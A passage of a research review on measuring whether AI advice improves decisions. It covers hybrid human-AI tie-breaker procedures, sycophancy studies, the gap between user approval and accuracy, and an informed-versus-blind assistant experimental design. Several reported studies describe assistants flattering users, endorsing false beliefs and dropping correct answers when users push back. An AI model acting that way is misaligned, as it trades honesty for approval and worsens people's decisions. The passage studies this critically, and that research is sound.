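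General well-being is also an imprecise measure of how good a decision is. Someone may choose a better job because of the assistant's advice and feel no different three weeks later, or feel worse while preparing to move. A single session had no detectable lasting benefit for well-being in the trial, but the trial can't show whether people made better choices about the problem they had discussed.

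### A second person instead of advice

An organization can also use the same AI without showing its answer to the person who decides first. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. In this procedure, a person and the AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

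The researchers calculated how this procedure would have performed on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with the answers of every possible pair of people who had judged the case unaided. They compared the results with the answers of people who had seen the AI's advice.

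The tie-breaker procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The advantage ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points in single datasets and came from cases where the person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, an independent tie-breaker chose its answer 71% of the time, while people who saw the advice adopted it 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the tie-breaker chose the correct answer 47% of the time.

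Out of every 100 cases, there were about 21 in which only the AI was right and 13 in which only the person was. The rates above then give these approximate results:

| How the 34 disagreements end | Correct where the AI was right | Correct where the person was right | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person sees the advice and decides | 7 | 10 | 17 or 18 |
| An independent second person decides | 15 | 6 | 21 |
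| The AI's answer always stands | 21 | 0 | 21 |

By this rough count, always accepting the AI's answer would have done as well as asking a second person. But the count uses averages across very different tasks, and the result varied between datasets. The tie-breaker narrowed the gap in datasets where people with advice did worse than the AI alone, and increased their lead where they did better. Organizations may also need a human to approve each decision for legal or ethical reasons, which would rule out the last row.

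The extra accuracy requires a second person to judge between 20% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. On average, each additional correct decision takes between seven and eight additional judgments. Hospitals might accept this extra work for cancer diagnoses, but few people would want it for sorting book reviews.

The tie-breaker procedure keeps the AI's answer hidden but also adds a second person, so some of the 4.45 points may come from having another person's opinion. To isolate the benefit of independence, researchers would need another group in which a second person settles disagreements after seeing the AI's advice.

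The procedure's advantage over advice also depends on people's accuracy. In the five datasets where the same people judged cases with and without AI, it beat advice by 8 points for the least accurate third of people and by 1.9 points for the most accurate third. The procedure works badly when the tie-breaker is little better than chance, as in the hotel-review task. There, some groups who saw the AI's answer with additional information, such as the AI's accuracy, did better than the procedure.

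Nobody ran the procedure live in this study. Real tie-breakers would know that a colleague and an AI had disagreed, which might make them more careful or more hesitant. The AI systems were also old, ranging from a simple text classifier for the hotel reviews to ChatGPT 3.5, which scored 52% on news headlines when the researchers counted "unsure" as wrong.

If the AI is much more accurate than people, using a human tie-breaker could be less accurate than using the AI alone. Berger and colleagues give a formula for the case where everyone's errors are independent. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 95% of the time, the tie-breaker procedure is right 89% of the time. People who see the AI's advice and respond to it at the average rates above would be right only 79% of the time.

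## Approval: why satisfied users are weak evidence of useful advice

Developers know much more about whether users liked an answer than about whether it improved a decision, because a thumbs-up button costs almost nothing, while comparing users who have an assistant with users who don't takes time and money. High ratings are good evidence of useful advice only if users can tell good advice from bad when they rate it, their ratings depend mainly on that judgment, and the advice they rate highly improves what they go on to do.

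In April 2025, OpenAI took users' approval as evidence that a ChatGPT update was good, and then had to withdraw it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used to train its GPT-4o model. Some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the small number of users in its trials seemed to like it. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the launch. The company had changed several things at once, so the ratings may not have been the main cause of the flattery. Whatever the cause, the trials failed to reveal the problem, because users seemed to like a version that OpenAI soon judged to be bad for them.

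### Rating an answer before the outcome is known

Users usually rate advice before they learn how their decision turned out. Until then, they can often only compare the advice with what they already believe. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) cites a result by Gentzkow and colleagues that people who judge a source by its agreement with their own reasoning come to overtrust like-minded sources, even if that reasoning is only slightly biased. In the paper's own model, people also scrutinize reports less when the reports confirm their views. Agreeable answers can therefore go uncriticized even if nobody intends to reward agreement.

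Suppose users answer yes-or-no questions and rate an assistant by how often it agrees with them. The table shows how often three assistants would agree with a well-informed user and with a user who has a misconception and is usually wrong:

| Assistant | Agrees with a user who is right 70% of the time | Agrees with a user who is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 90% of the time | 66% | 42% |
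| Independent, right 60% of the time | 54% | 48% |
| Copies the user | 100% | 100% |

The well-informed user ranks the two independent assistants correctly but puts the copying one above both. The misinformed user also puts the copying one first, and ranks the worse independent assistant above the better one. Ratings based on agreement are therefore least reliable when they come from the people who most need advice.

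In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 interactions from ordinary use that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI classifier flagged those that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming that others were persecuting the user or by scripting messages to a partner word for word. Users approved of the flagged interactions more often than average. They also approved more often than average when they had visibly adopted false beliefs, but much less often than average when they had acted on the assistant's words in ways they often regretted.

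The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because regret was one of the signs the classifier picked up. The high ratings from users who had adopted false beliefs are more informative, since those users apparently didn't know anything had gone wrong. The data cover only conversations that users chose to rate and can't show how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

### Four versions of one assistant

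Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. They told another to be mildly sycophantic and a third to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the default version no special instructions. On neutral knowledge questions, all four were right 53% or 54% of the time. Large differences appeared only when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer.

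In the first of two user studies, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals, such as making a four-day workweek standard, with one of the versions and then rated that version on five-point scales. In the second, 198 other people each wrote two emails, including a complaint that a shop had sent the wrong headphones. They got feedback from one of the versions at least twice and revised their drafts, which another AI model graded from 0 to 5.

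| Version | Correct under pressure | Respect, compared with objective version | Satisfaction, compared with objective version | Average gain in writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | | | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

The most accurate version got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, and participants trusted it less than the default version. The other three got similar ratings, even though their accuracy under pressure ranged from 59.6% to 8.7%. A developer who relied on ratings from conversations like these would not have noticed that the strongly sycophantic version gave up almost every correct answer when a user objected.

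However, Naveed and Fain measured accuracy, approval and writing quality in three different tasks. The policy questions had no correct answers, so participants had little chance to reward accuracy, and the study doesn't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. The instructions also changed both the assistant's tone and its readiness to agree. Participants may have disliked the objective version's tone, and might have accepted the same criticism if it had been warmer.

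The writing study found no significant difference in final quality between the versions (p = 0.959), but it could have missed a modest one. The objective version could have changed final scores by anywhere from −0.13 to +0.18 points relative to the default, and the average gain across all participants was only 0.30. People who used the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, so they may have worked harder without producing a noticeably better email. No group revised without feedback, so some or all of the gain could have come from participants reconsidering their drafts.

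### Agreement in personal conflicts

Agreement can raise ratings regardless of tone, according to three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behavior or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either validated or challenged what they had done.

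The table shows how the endorsing replies changed participants' answers on seven-point scales, compared with the critical replies:

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends | Rating of the reply's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, in a warm or neutral tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, with a human or AI label | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
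| Own conflict, in a live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Participants rated replies more highly when those replies made them less willing to apologize or change their behavior. They also trusted the assistant that endorsed them more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those the assistant had criticized apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had endorsed.

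A warm, human-like tone did not significantly change participants' ratings of the replies' quality or their judgments of the conflict. This makes it less likely that tone alone explains the low ratings of Naveed and Fain's objective version, although the tasks were very different. Participants rated a reply about 0.6 points higher when they thought a person had written it, but it influenced their judgment no more than the same reply labeled as AI. A higher rating therefore didn't mean more influence.

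Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because participants often read neutral replies as mild endorsements. The gap in ratings could therefore come from people liking endorsement, disliking criticism, or both. In the live chats, nobody outside the conflict had judged who was at fault, so some participants who became more certain they were right may have been right. The imagined conflicts had a clearer benchmark, but it was the verdict of a single online community.

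### Novices who did not notice the difference

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) measured approval and performance in the same task. The researchers asked 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, in varying order. Both chatbots were given information about the student's misconceptions, but the highly sycophantic one was told to support the student's ideas anyway. The other did not get this instruction and tended to correct the mistakes.

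Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in their program's performance with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, the latter not significantly different from no improvement. Yet they rated the two similarly for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 24 students mentioned no difference related to sycophancy. Some had noticed that one chatbot's answers were less useful but blamed themselves. One thought their own uninformed questions had made the work go badly, and another thought the chatbot hadn't suggested alternatives because they hadn't asked for any. Users who blame themselves for bad advice have no reason to give the assistant a lower rating.

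One student also gave the better chatbot a low rating for reliability because it had corrected the student's mistake. The student thought a program was not overfitting (adapting too closely to its training data). The chatbot correctly said that it was, but the student ignored the correction.

Students did rate the less sycophantic chatbot higher on some more specific questions. They said it had helped them consider more alternative ideas, their program had improved more, and they had been more engaged. They could see their program's performance scores, which probably helped them judge the improvement. A company that has to rely on surveys might therefore learn more by asking whether the assistant raised something new than whether it was helpful. The evidence for this is thin, because Bo and colleagues asked only 24 people eight questions, and the significant differences had p-values between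 0.02 and 0.04. The helpfulness ratings were similar, but a study this small could have missed a modest difference.

The performance gap may also be larger than it would be with ordinary assistants. The researchers designed one chatbot to reinforce misconceptions, and they helped both chatbots identify misconceptions that an ordinary assistant would have to recognize by itself.

### Better-liked advice and the same donations

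In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants rated ChatGPT far above human advisors, but their donations did not clearly differ between the two. In the chat logs, ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while human advisors wrote about 65. It also gave more facts about the charity and explained its recommendations more often. Some of its advantage in the ratings may therefore reflect real effort and knowledge.

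ChatGPT also affirmed the participant's plan more often than human advisors did, in 87% of conversations compared with 47%. Participants rated its advice as more reassuring and closer to their initial opinion. With both kinds of advisor, participants who saw more agreement also tended to see less manipulation (a correlation of about −0.4), though this doesn't show which impression came first.

More than a third of the people with a human advisor did not believe that they were talking to a human. Their disbelief doesn't explain the ratings, because ChatGPT kept its advantage on the main measures when the researchers excluded them.

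The similarity in donations is less certain than the difference in ratings. People who consulted ChatGPT gave £4.60 less on average than people without advice, and the reported statistics are compatible with a true effect from about £10 less to £1 more. In the paper's Bayesian analysis, the data were only 2.4 times as likely if the advice had no effect as if it had one.

### When users prefer the less agreeable assistant

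Users sometimes give more agreeable assistants lower ratings. In the 30-task experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, participants rated the assistant after each chat and said whether they wanted the same one for a later task. The researchers acted on some of these choices, so participants had a reason to answer honestly. Participants rated the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the default on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, although this last difference was only marginally significant.

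These ratings correctly favored the less sycophantic assistant, which stated more facts and gave the correct answer more often on tasks that had one. Participants also preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, rating it 0.18 points more useful. They were more likely to want an assistant's help on tasks with a correct answer, where it could help most. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users don't need to wait for the outcome to recognize an answer that ignores the question or contains an obvious mistake.

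But the preference for the less sycophantic assistant was tiny, at 0.07 points. The researchers could detect it because they had about 10,000 ratings, which gave a standard error of 0.017. With 200 ratings, the standard error would be around 0.12, and the difference would be too small to detect. The gaps of about half a point in Naveed and Fain's study also suggest that an assistant can lose far more approval by disagreeing than it gains by being informative.

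The apparent conflict with Cheng and colleagues may come from what each experiment compared. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism, while the 30-task experiment compared an assistant that already favored the user's side with one that favored it more. Naveed and Fain made both kinds of comparison and found that users rated the objective version lower but rated the default and sycophantic versions about the same. These results suggest that approval rises with agreement up to roughly the level of ordinary assistants, then levels off or falls slightly. If so, developers who follow users' ratings have little reason to make their assistants more agreeable, but may lose approval by making them much less agreeable.

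### Reassurance as a benefit

Some users consult an assistant for reassurance or for help putting their own view into words. The manager may have settled on eight weeks after careful thought and want encouragement before a difficult meeting, or a clear explanation for the client. An assistant that provides this has done what the user asked, so the conversation is useful even if its marginal information value is zero.

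These benefits are a reason to measure more things, but they don't make satisfaction a measure of information. Suppose 100 managers ask whether their estimates are realistic, and 30 of the estimates are much too short. One assistant reassures all 100. Another checks the project plans, reassures the 70 whose estimates are sound and warns the rest. If managers are satisfied only when reassured, the first assistant scores 100% and the second 70%, because the first also reassured the 30 managers who needed a warning.

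Reassurance can also depend on a mistaken belief about where it comes from. It doesn't always, since a friend's "you'll be fine" before an exam can comfort someone who knows the friend hasn't checked anything. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the endorsing assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so at least some of them seem to have taken its support for an independent judgment. They might have found it less comforting if they had known it would support them regardless. An evaluator could test this by telling some users how the assistant comes to support them and seeing whether they still value its support.

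Users may reasonably care more about comfort than accuracy, especially when a decision is already final, but that doesn't justify a company presenting their satisfaction as evidence that they make better decisions. Users' ratings also leave out harm to other people, such as a friend who never receives an apology or a client who is promised an unrealistic date.

Researchers can ask about approval and information separately. A trial registered as *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* has participants answer multiple-choice questions, state what they believe about an AI's answer, and rate that answer with up to five stars. Participants have separate incentives to answer accurately, report their beliefs truthfully, and base their ratings on the kind of answer they would like an assistant to give. They can therefore give five stars to an answer they think is probably wrong.

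Reassurance needs separate measures, such as how anxious users feel before and after the conversation and whether they are still glad they had it once they know the outcome. To measure help with wording, researchers could ask readers how well they understand the user's view and ask the user whether the text still expresses it. If putting a view into words also leads users to correct it, that counts as an improvement in the decision. Comparing these users with a control group that writes out its reasons without an assistant would show how much of the improvement came from the assistant.

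## An evaluation design that separates information, influence and reconsideration

One experiment with three randomly assigned groups can measure how much information an assistant offers, how much it influences users, and how much they would have improved by answering again without it. The design below takes the initial answer from the judge-advisor experiment, the random comparison with users who have no assistant from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, and the best possible combination of initial answer and advice from Guo and colleagues. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 doctors diagnose written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4, and compared an assistant that receives the user's answer with one that doesn't.

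### The procedure

1. Each user answers 20 yes-or-no questions alone and states how likely each answer is to be correct. The researchers know the right answers and pay users for accuracy.
2. Software assigns each user at random to one of three groups. The unaided group answers the same questions again. Another group consults an "informed" assistant, which receives each question together with the user's initial answer. The remaining group consults a "blind" assistant, which is the same model but receives only the question.
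3. The software saves all the advice. It also sends the unaided group's questions to the blind assistant, without showing anyone the replies.
4. All users give a final answer and a new probability, taking as long as they like. Those who had an assistant then rate it, before they learn the right answers.
5. The researchers score both sets of answers. Using the algorithm described earlier, they estimate how often an ideal decision-maker would be right given the user's initial answer, their confidence and the advice.

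*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes the hidden replies in step 3 as silent deployment. Researchers can pair these replies with the unaided users' initial answers, so data from that group also helps them estimate the best way to combine the two.

The software should control what the assistant receives, because users make mistakes and models don't reliably ignore text they are told to ignore. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors pasted the text into the assistant themselves, and 6 of the 43 who were supposed to include their own answers did not always follow the instructions. The researchers also told the model to disregard the doctor's answers in its own analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, that analysis still included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had received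 them, compared with 3% when it had not.

Recording everyone's initial answer avoids another problem in that trial. Doctors with the blind assistant saw its advice before forming their own view and scored 85%, while doctors with the informed assistant saw it afterwards and scored 82%. Comparing these scores mixes the effect of hiding the doctor's view from the assistant with the effect of getting advice early. The trial also had no unaided second attempt. The 75% score for doctors without AI came from the initial answers of those who later used the informed assistant, so their gain of about 7 points includes any effect of reconsidering their answers.

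### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. They show results per 100 questions:

| | Unaided | Informed assistant | Blind assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advice that differs from the first answer | | 22 | 44 |
| Answers changed | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Correct at the end | 62 | 68 | 72 |
| Correct with the best combination | | 71 | 80 |
| Average final confidence | 65% | 79% | 73% |
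| Average rating out of 5 | | 4.3 | 3.9 |

Four subtractions divide the distance between the initial answers and the best combination with the blind assistant:

| Quantity | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration effect | unaided second answer − initial answer | 62 − 60 = 2 points |
| Contribution in ordinary use | informed assistant − unaided second answer | 68 − 62 = 6 points |
| Loss from showing the view | blind assistant − informed assistant | 72 − 68 = 4 points |
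| Information left unused | best combination − blind assistant | 80 − 72 = 8 points |

The last two quantities need different remedies. A developer could recover the 4 points by keeping the user's answer out of the prompt. To recover some of the 8 points, the developer would have to help users recognize when the assistant is right, for example by showing what its answer is based on.

Influence is measured by the number of changed answers. Unaided users changed 6 answers, users of the informed assistant changed 12, and users of the blind assistant changed 20, so the net influence is 6 changes for the informed assistant and 14 for the blind one. The switch fraction would again be higher for the more agreeable assistant, which is the informed one, at 55% (12 of 22 disagreements) compared with 45% (20 of 44).

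The blind assistant is right on 78 questions, and an ideal decision-maker would usually follow it. The exception is 5 questions where the user is very sure of a different answer and is right 70% of the time. Siding with the user on those adds 2 correct answers, which brings the best combination of the user's view and the assistant's advice to 80%. The informed assistant switches to the user's answer in half of their disagreements, including many where the user is wrong. Its accuracy falls to 70%, and the best combination falls to 71%. Showing the assistant the user's view therefore removes 9 points of information. The accuracy of users' final decisions falls by only 4 points because they make better use of the information that remains, ending 3 points below the best combination instead of 8.

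An evaluation based on ratings or confidence would have favored the informed assistant, even though its users are right less often. They are 79% confident in their answers but right 68% of the time, while users of the blind assistant are 73% confident and right 72% of the time.

The marginal information value is 80 − 60 = 20 points only if an ideal decision-maker could get no more than 60 questions right from the initial answers alone. If it could get 63 right, the value would be 17. The estimate of 80% also depends on how good the researchers' predictor is, and a weak one will make the unused information look smaller than it is. Guo and colleagues therefore compared results from linear regression, gradient boosting and neural networks. The ideal decision-maker doesn't know what occurs to users when they think again, so very good users could in principle beat it.

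### How many users the experiment needs

The hardest of these differences to detect is the 4-point loss from showing the view, because it compares two groups that both have an assistant. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

independent answers. With rates of 0.68 and 0.72, this is 7.85 × 0.419 ÷ 0.0016, or about 2,060.

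If each user answers 20 questions, the answers aren't independent, because some users are better than others. The required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + 19ρ, where ρ is the correlation between answers from the same user. With a correlation of 0.05, each group needs about 4,000 answers, or 200 users. With 0.1, it needs about 300 users, so three groups would take 600 to 900 people. Each user should get a random selection from a large pool of questions, since a result based on the same 20 questions might not hold for other questions.

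Everett and colleagues designed their trial to detect a difference of 10 points. Their estimate favored the blind assistant by 3 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The result is therefore consistent with either a 4-point loss from showing the assistant the doctor's view or no loss.

Researchers could recruit fewer people by having each user answer some questions unaided, some with the informed assistant and some with the blind one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* used this approach, with three or four tasks per condition for each participant. The assistant's effect did not differ significantly between the first five tasks and the last five, so there was little sign that earlier chats changed later decisions. But those tasks had little in common, and users who answer many similar questions may learn from the assistant or stop checking its answers.

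Wang and Baiocchi define separate effects for these changes. The immediate effect is what assistance does the first time someone uses it, and the habituation effect is how much that changes with repeated use. The two add up to the global effect, the difference between always and never having the assistant. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the assistant with people who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials, only 51 of which dealt with changes in behavior over time.

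Suppose an assistant adds 9 points at first, but users gradually check its answers less, which reduces the gain by 3. The global effect is then 6 points, from 62% to 68%. If relying on the assistant also makes users' unaided answers 2 points worse, at 60%, an experiment that switches the same users back and forth would show an effect of 8 points. Assigning each user to one condition avoids this error. To measure how users change, Wang and Baiocchi propose that some users have the assistant throughout, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at staggered times.

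Random order also matters when users switch between conditions. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a study in which participants checked health claims, the first four with AI and the last four without. In one group, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2%. Losing the AI probably explains much of the drop, but fatigue could also explain it, and the paper warns that the gap doesn't measure the AI's effect.

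### Users who wouldn't have shared their view

Asking for an initial answer may make users more likely to reveal it, and the informed assistant receives every user's answer. Reif and colleagues found that people shared their view in only 20% to 50% of requests to human advisors. If users shared theirs with an assistant at the same rate, and sharing always reduced the assistant's contribution by 4 points, the average loss in ordinary use would be 0.8 to 2 points. The contribution would then be 8 to 9 points instead of 6.

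Researchers can check this with a fourth group, whose members chat freely with the assistant and give only a final answer. This group's success rate shows how well users do with the assistant when they aren't asked to commit to an answer first. Because assignment is random, the other groups' initial answers can serve as this group's baseline. Researchers can also count how many members of the fourth group reveal a view during the chat, and how early they do so.

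### Facts and conclusions

Hiding the user's view can also hide information that the assistant needs. The manager might write, "Two engineers are on leave until May, so I think eight weeks." The blind assistant should receive the fact about leave but not the estimate. Researchers can include all the relevant facts in test questions. When users bring their own problems, the software can provide separate boxes for the facts and the user's conclusion, and send the blind assistant only the facts.

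Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how much conclusions alone can change an assistant's answer. They gave 8 models, in 21 configurations, the facts of 61 published medical cases and asked for a list of possible diagnoses. They then repeated the request with a clinician's reasoning attached and told the model to do its own analysis. The reasoning was either an expert version that included the correct diagnosis or a misleading version that left it out.

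The models listed the correct diagnosis more often when given the expert's reasoning, by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and less often when given the misleading reasoning, by 5.4 points. These figures don't show that sharing conclusions is better. As Lopez and colleagues point out, part of the 20.4-point gain came from models repeating a diagnosis they had just read, and a doctor who already has the right diagnosis on their list learns little from seeing it again. The doctor most needs the assistant's help when the reasoning is misleading.

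The damage also varied a great deal between models. Misleading reasoning lowered GPT-4o's score by 29.8 points but made no significant difference to Gemini 3 Pro's. Researchers therefore have to remeasure the loss from showing the view for each new assistant.

Besides hiding the conclusion, a warning can also limit the damage. When the clinician's text began by saying they weren't confident in their reasoning, GPT-5 recovered the 10 points it had lost to misleading reasoning and kept its gain from the expert's reasoning. Researchers could test this by adding a group whose assistant receives the user's answer with a warning that it may be wrong.

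Facts are hard to separate from conclusions because a user's choice of facts reflects what they already believe. A doctor who suspects appendicitis will report where the pain is and may forget to mention a recent trip abroad. Researchers can test for such leaks by having another model predict each user's initial answer from the facts they entered. If its predictions are much better than those based on the question alone, the assistant is only partly blind to the user's initial answer. The opposite problem arises when a conclusion contains knowledge that the user can't put into words, such as an experienced manager's feeling that a supplier will be late. The blind assistant never receives that knowledge, but the user still has it when deciding.

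### Conversations with several turns

A blind assistant may learn the user's view as soon as the user replies. Researchers could prevent this by ending the exchange after one answer, but that would leave out the follow-up questions that make assistants useful. Alternatively, they could let the conversation continue and compare all users by assigned group, including those who reveal their view. This would measure the effect of hiding the view at the start of a conversation, which a developer could also do in practice.

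After a blind first answer, the outcome depends on how the assistant handles disagreement. Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician argue with each model after it had chosen a diagnosis. GPT-4o switched from a wrong diagnosis to the correct one every time, but also from a correct diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering usually kept their original diagnosis, accepting about 27% of the valid corrections and 6% to 7% of the wrong ones. With GPT-4o, most of the benefit of a blind first answer could disappear once the user objects.

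The software should therefore save the assistant's first recommendation separately. If researchers estimate the best combination from the last recommendation instead, they may count something the user said in the chat as information from the assistant. Asking users for their current answer after each reply would show when they change their minds, but the repeated questions could make them reconsider. Researchers could limit this by asking only a random half of users.

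*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* offers another way to separate the assistant's behavior from the user's. The researchers rated complete chats, which averaged about nine messages, and also rated the assistant's replies to 60 standard opening messages. No participant could influence those replies. Users who leaned in opposite directions still ended up further apart when those replies were more one-sided.

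### Simulated users

Recruiting hundreds of people is expensive, so many evaluations have a language model play the user. The Decision Lab's *Measuring Sycophancy in LLM Advisors* describes a benchmark in which one model simulates people seeking advice and another scores the assistant's replies. This method can measure how often an assistant agrees when it shouldn't, but it can't measure whether the advice improves people's decisions, because nobody makes a decision in the test.

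Simulated users also behave differently from people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people complete 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were more cooperative, gave more of their information at the start, and tended to change course without complaining when the agent made a mistake. They also rated the conversations more favorably. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to people, while separate groups of people scored 93 when compared with one another. A simulator that rarely pushes back would be especially misleading in a study of sycophancy, because some assistants abandon correct answers only when users push back.

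The choice of simulator can change results by more than the effect under study. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same agent completed 67% of its tasks when one model played the customer and 76% when another did. That 9-point gap is more than twice the 4 points in the worked example. Simulated results also differed from results with real Americans by an average of 15 points across levels of difficulty. The error was 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

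Simulated users work better for ranking and training assistants. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that simulators with detailed user profiles ranked assistants for math tutoring and document writing much as people did, with a correlation of about 0.7. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) judges simulators by whether assistants trained with them do well with real people. One passed, with people preferring the assistant trained with it to the original 58% of the time. Both results concern what people like, though, and people can prefer an assistant that doesn't improve their decisions.

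Researchers can run part of the three-group experiment without simulated users. They can collect initial answers from real people once, send them to the informed and blind versions of any number of assistants, and estimate the best combination for each to measure how much information each assistant offers. Only the final answers, confidence and ratings require people to read the advice, so researchers can save that more expensive stage for the most promising assistants.

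### The cost of advice

Advice takes time to read and to argue with. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, argue that an advisor's value is the improvement in decisions minus the cost of the time that experts spend on its advice, especially when it contradicts them. For the three-group experiment, this becomes

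net value = (contribution × value of a correct decision) − (extra time × cost of time)

Suppose users of the informed assistant spend two minutes longer on each question than unaided users. Over 100 questions, they spend 200 extra minutes and get 6 more right, or about 33 minutes for each additional correct answer. The blind assistant disagrees more often, so its users might spend three extra minutes per question. They get 10 more right than unaided users, or 30 minutes for each additional correct answer. Either assistant is worth using if a correct answer is worth an hour of the user's time, but not if it is worth only ten minutes.

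A further unaided group with the same extra time would show whether users could do just as well by thinking for longer.

Wolczynski and colleagues propose that an assistant should stay silent when its advice is unlikely to be worth the effort. In simulations based on real data, their selective advisors added more value than advisors that always spoke. They assume that advice can help only when it contradicts the expert. This is true if only the expert's answer matters, but a doctor can also use independent agreement to decide that a further test is unnecessary. An assistant that stays silent whenever it agrees would still convey this agreement, as long as the doctor knows what its silence means.

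Researchers should compare both accuracy and time between the groups as originally assigned. Everett and colleagues found that doctors took 631 seconds per case with the blind assistant and 688 with the informed one, a difference that was not significant. It became significant when they excluded the six doctors who had not followed the instructions. But all six came from the same group, so the comparison was no longer between the groups as randomly assigned.

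### Questions without a correct answer

When a question has no correct answer, researchers can keep the three groups and replace accuracy with another measure.

One substitute is the number of relevant considerations that the assistant raised and the user had not. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* listed 201 considerations across 30 tasks and used a model to mark which ones the assistant mentioned, but it did not record which ones participants already had in mind. Recording this would require asking users for their reasons along with their initial answer. People leave out reasons that seem obvious, so users should also see the assistant's points after their final decision and mark any they had already thought of.

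Another measure is whether users who lean in opposite directions end up closer together. It doesn't require a list of considerations, but an assistant that gives everyone the same bad recommendation would score very well. Good information can also move people apart. If two people learn that shares often fall in the short run, the one saving for a house next year should buy fewer, while the one saving for retirement may have no reason to change. The result can depend on which gap researchers measure. In the 30-task experiment, the default assistant brought choices closer together but did not significantly change the gap in how sure the two sides were that their own direction was right.

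Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, show why both measures can miss something. They used a questionnaire to find out what 121 people valued, then showed them three AI advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a parent has to choose between a promotion and more time with their children. For a parent who puts family first and hasn't yet thought about money or later job offers, the replies would score as follows:

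| Advice | Raises something new | Pushes towards the other choice |
|---|---|---|
| Decline, because being present is how you care for your children | No | No |
| Decline, because it keeps you free for a bigger offer later | Yes | No |
| Accept, because the extra money is how you will care for them in the long run | Yes | Yes |

Counting new considerations gives the same score to the bigger offer and the extra money, although this parent may not care about the bigger offer. Researchers can correct for this by asking users how much each new point matters to them. Measuring movement gives the bigger offer no credit, even if it leads the parent to decline in a way that keeps the employer interested. An evaluator who checked only whether the advice matched the parent's decision couldn't tell whether the advice added anything to the parent's own reasons.

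When participants chose which advisor they would want to ask, 40% of their choices went to the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. The advisor that matched both their decision and their values got 31%, and the one that matched only their decision got 29%. People may therefore welcome disagreement from an advisor that shares their values. But Park and colleagues measured which advisor people chose, not whether the advice changed their decisions. They also inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have preferred the opposite one.

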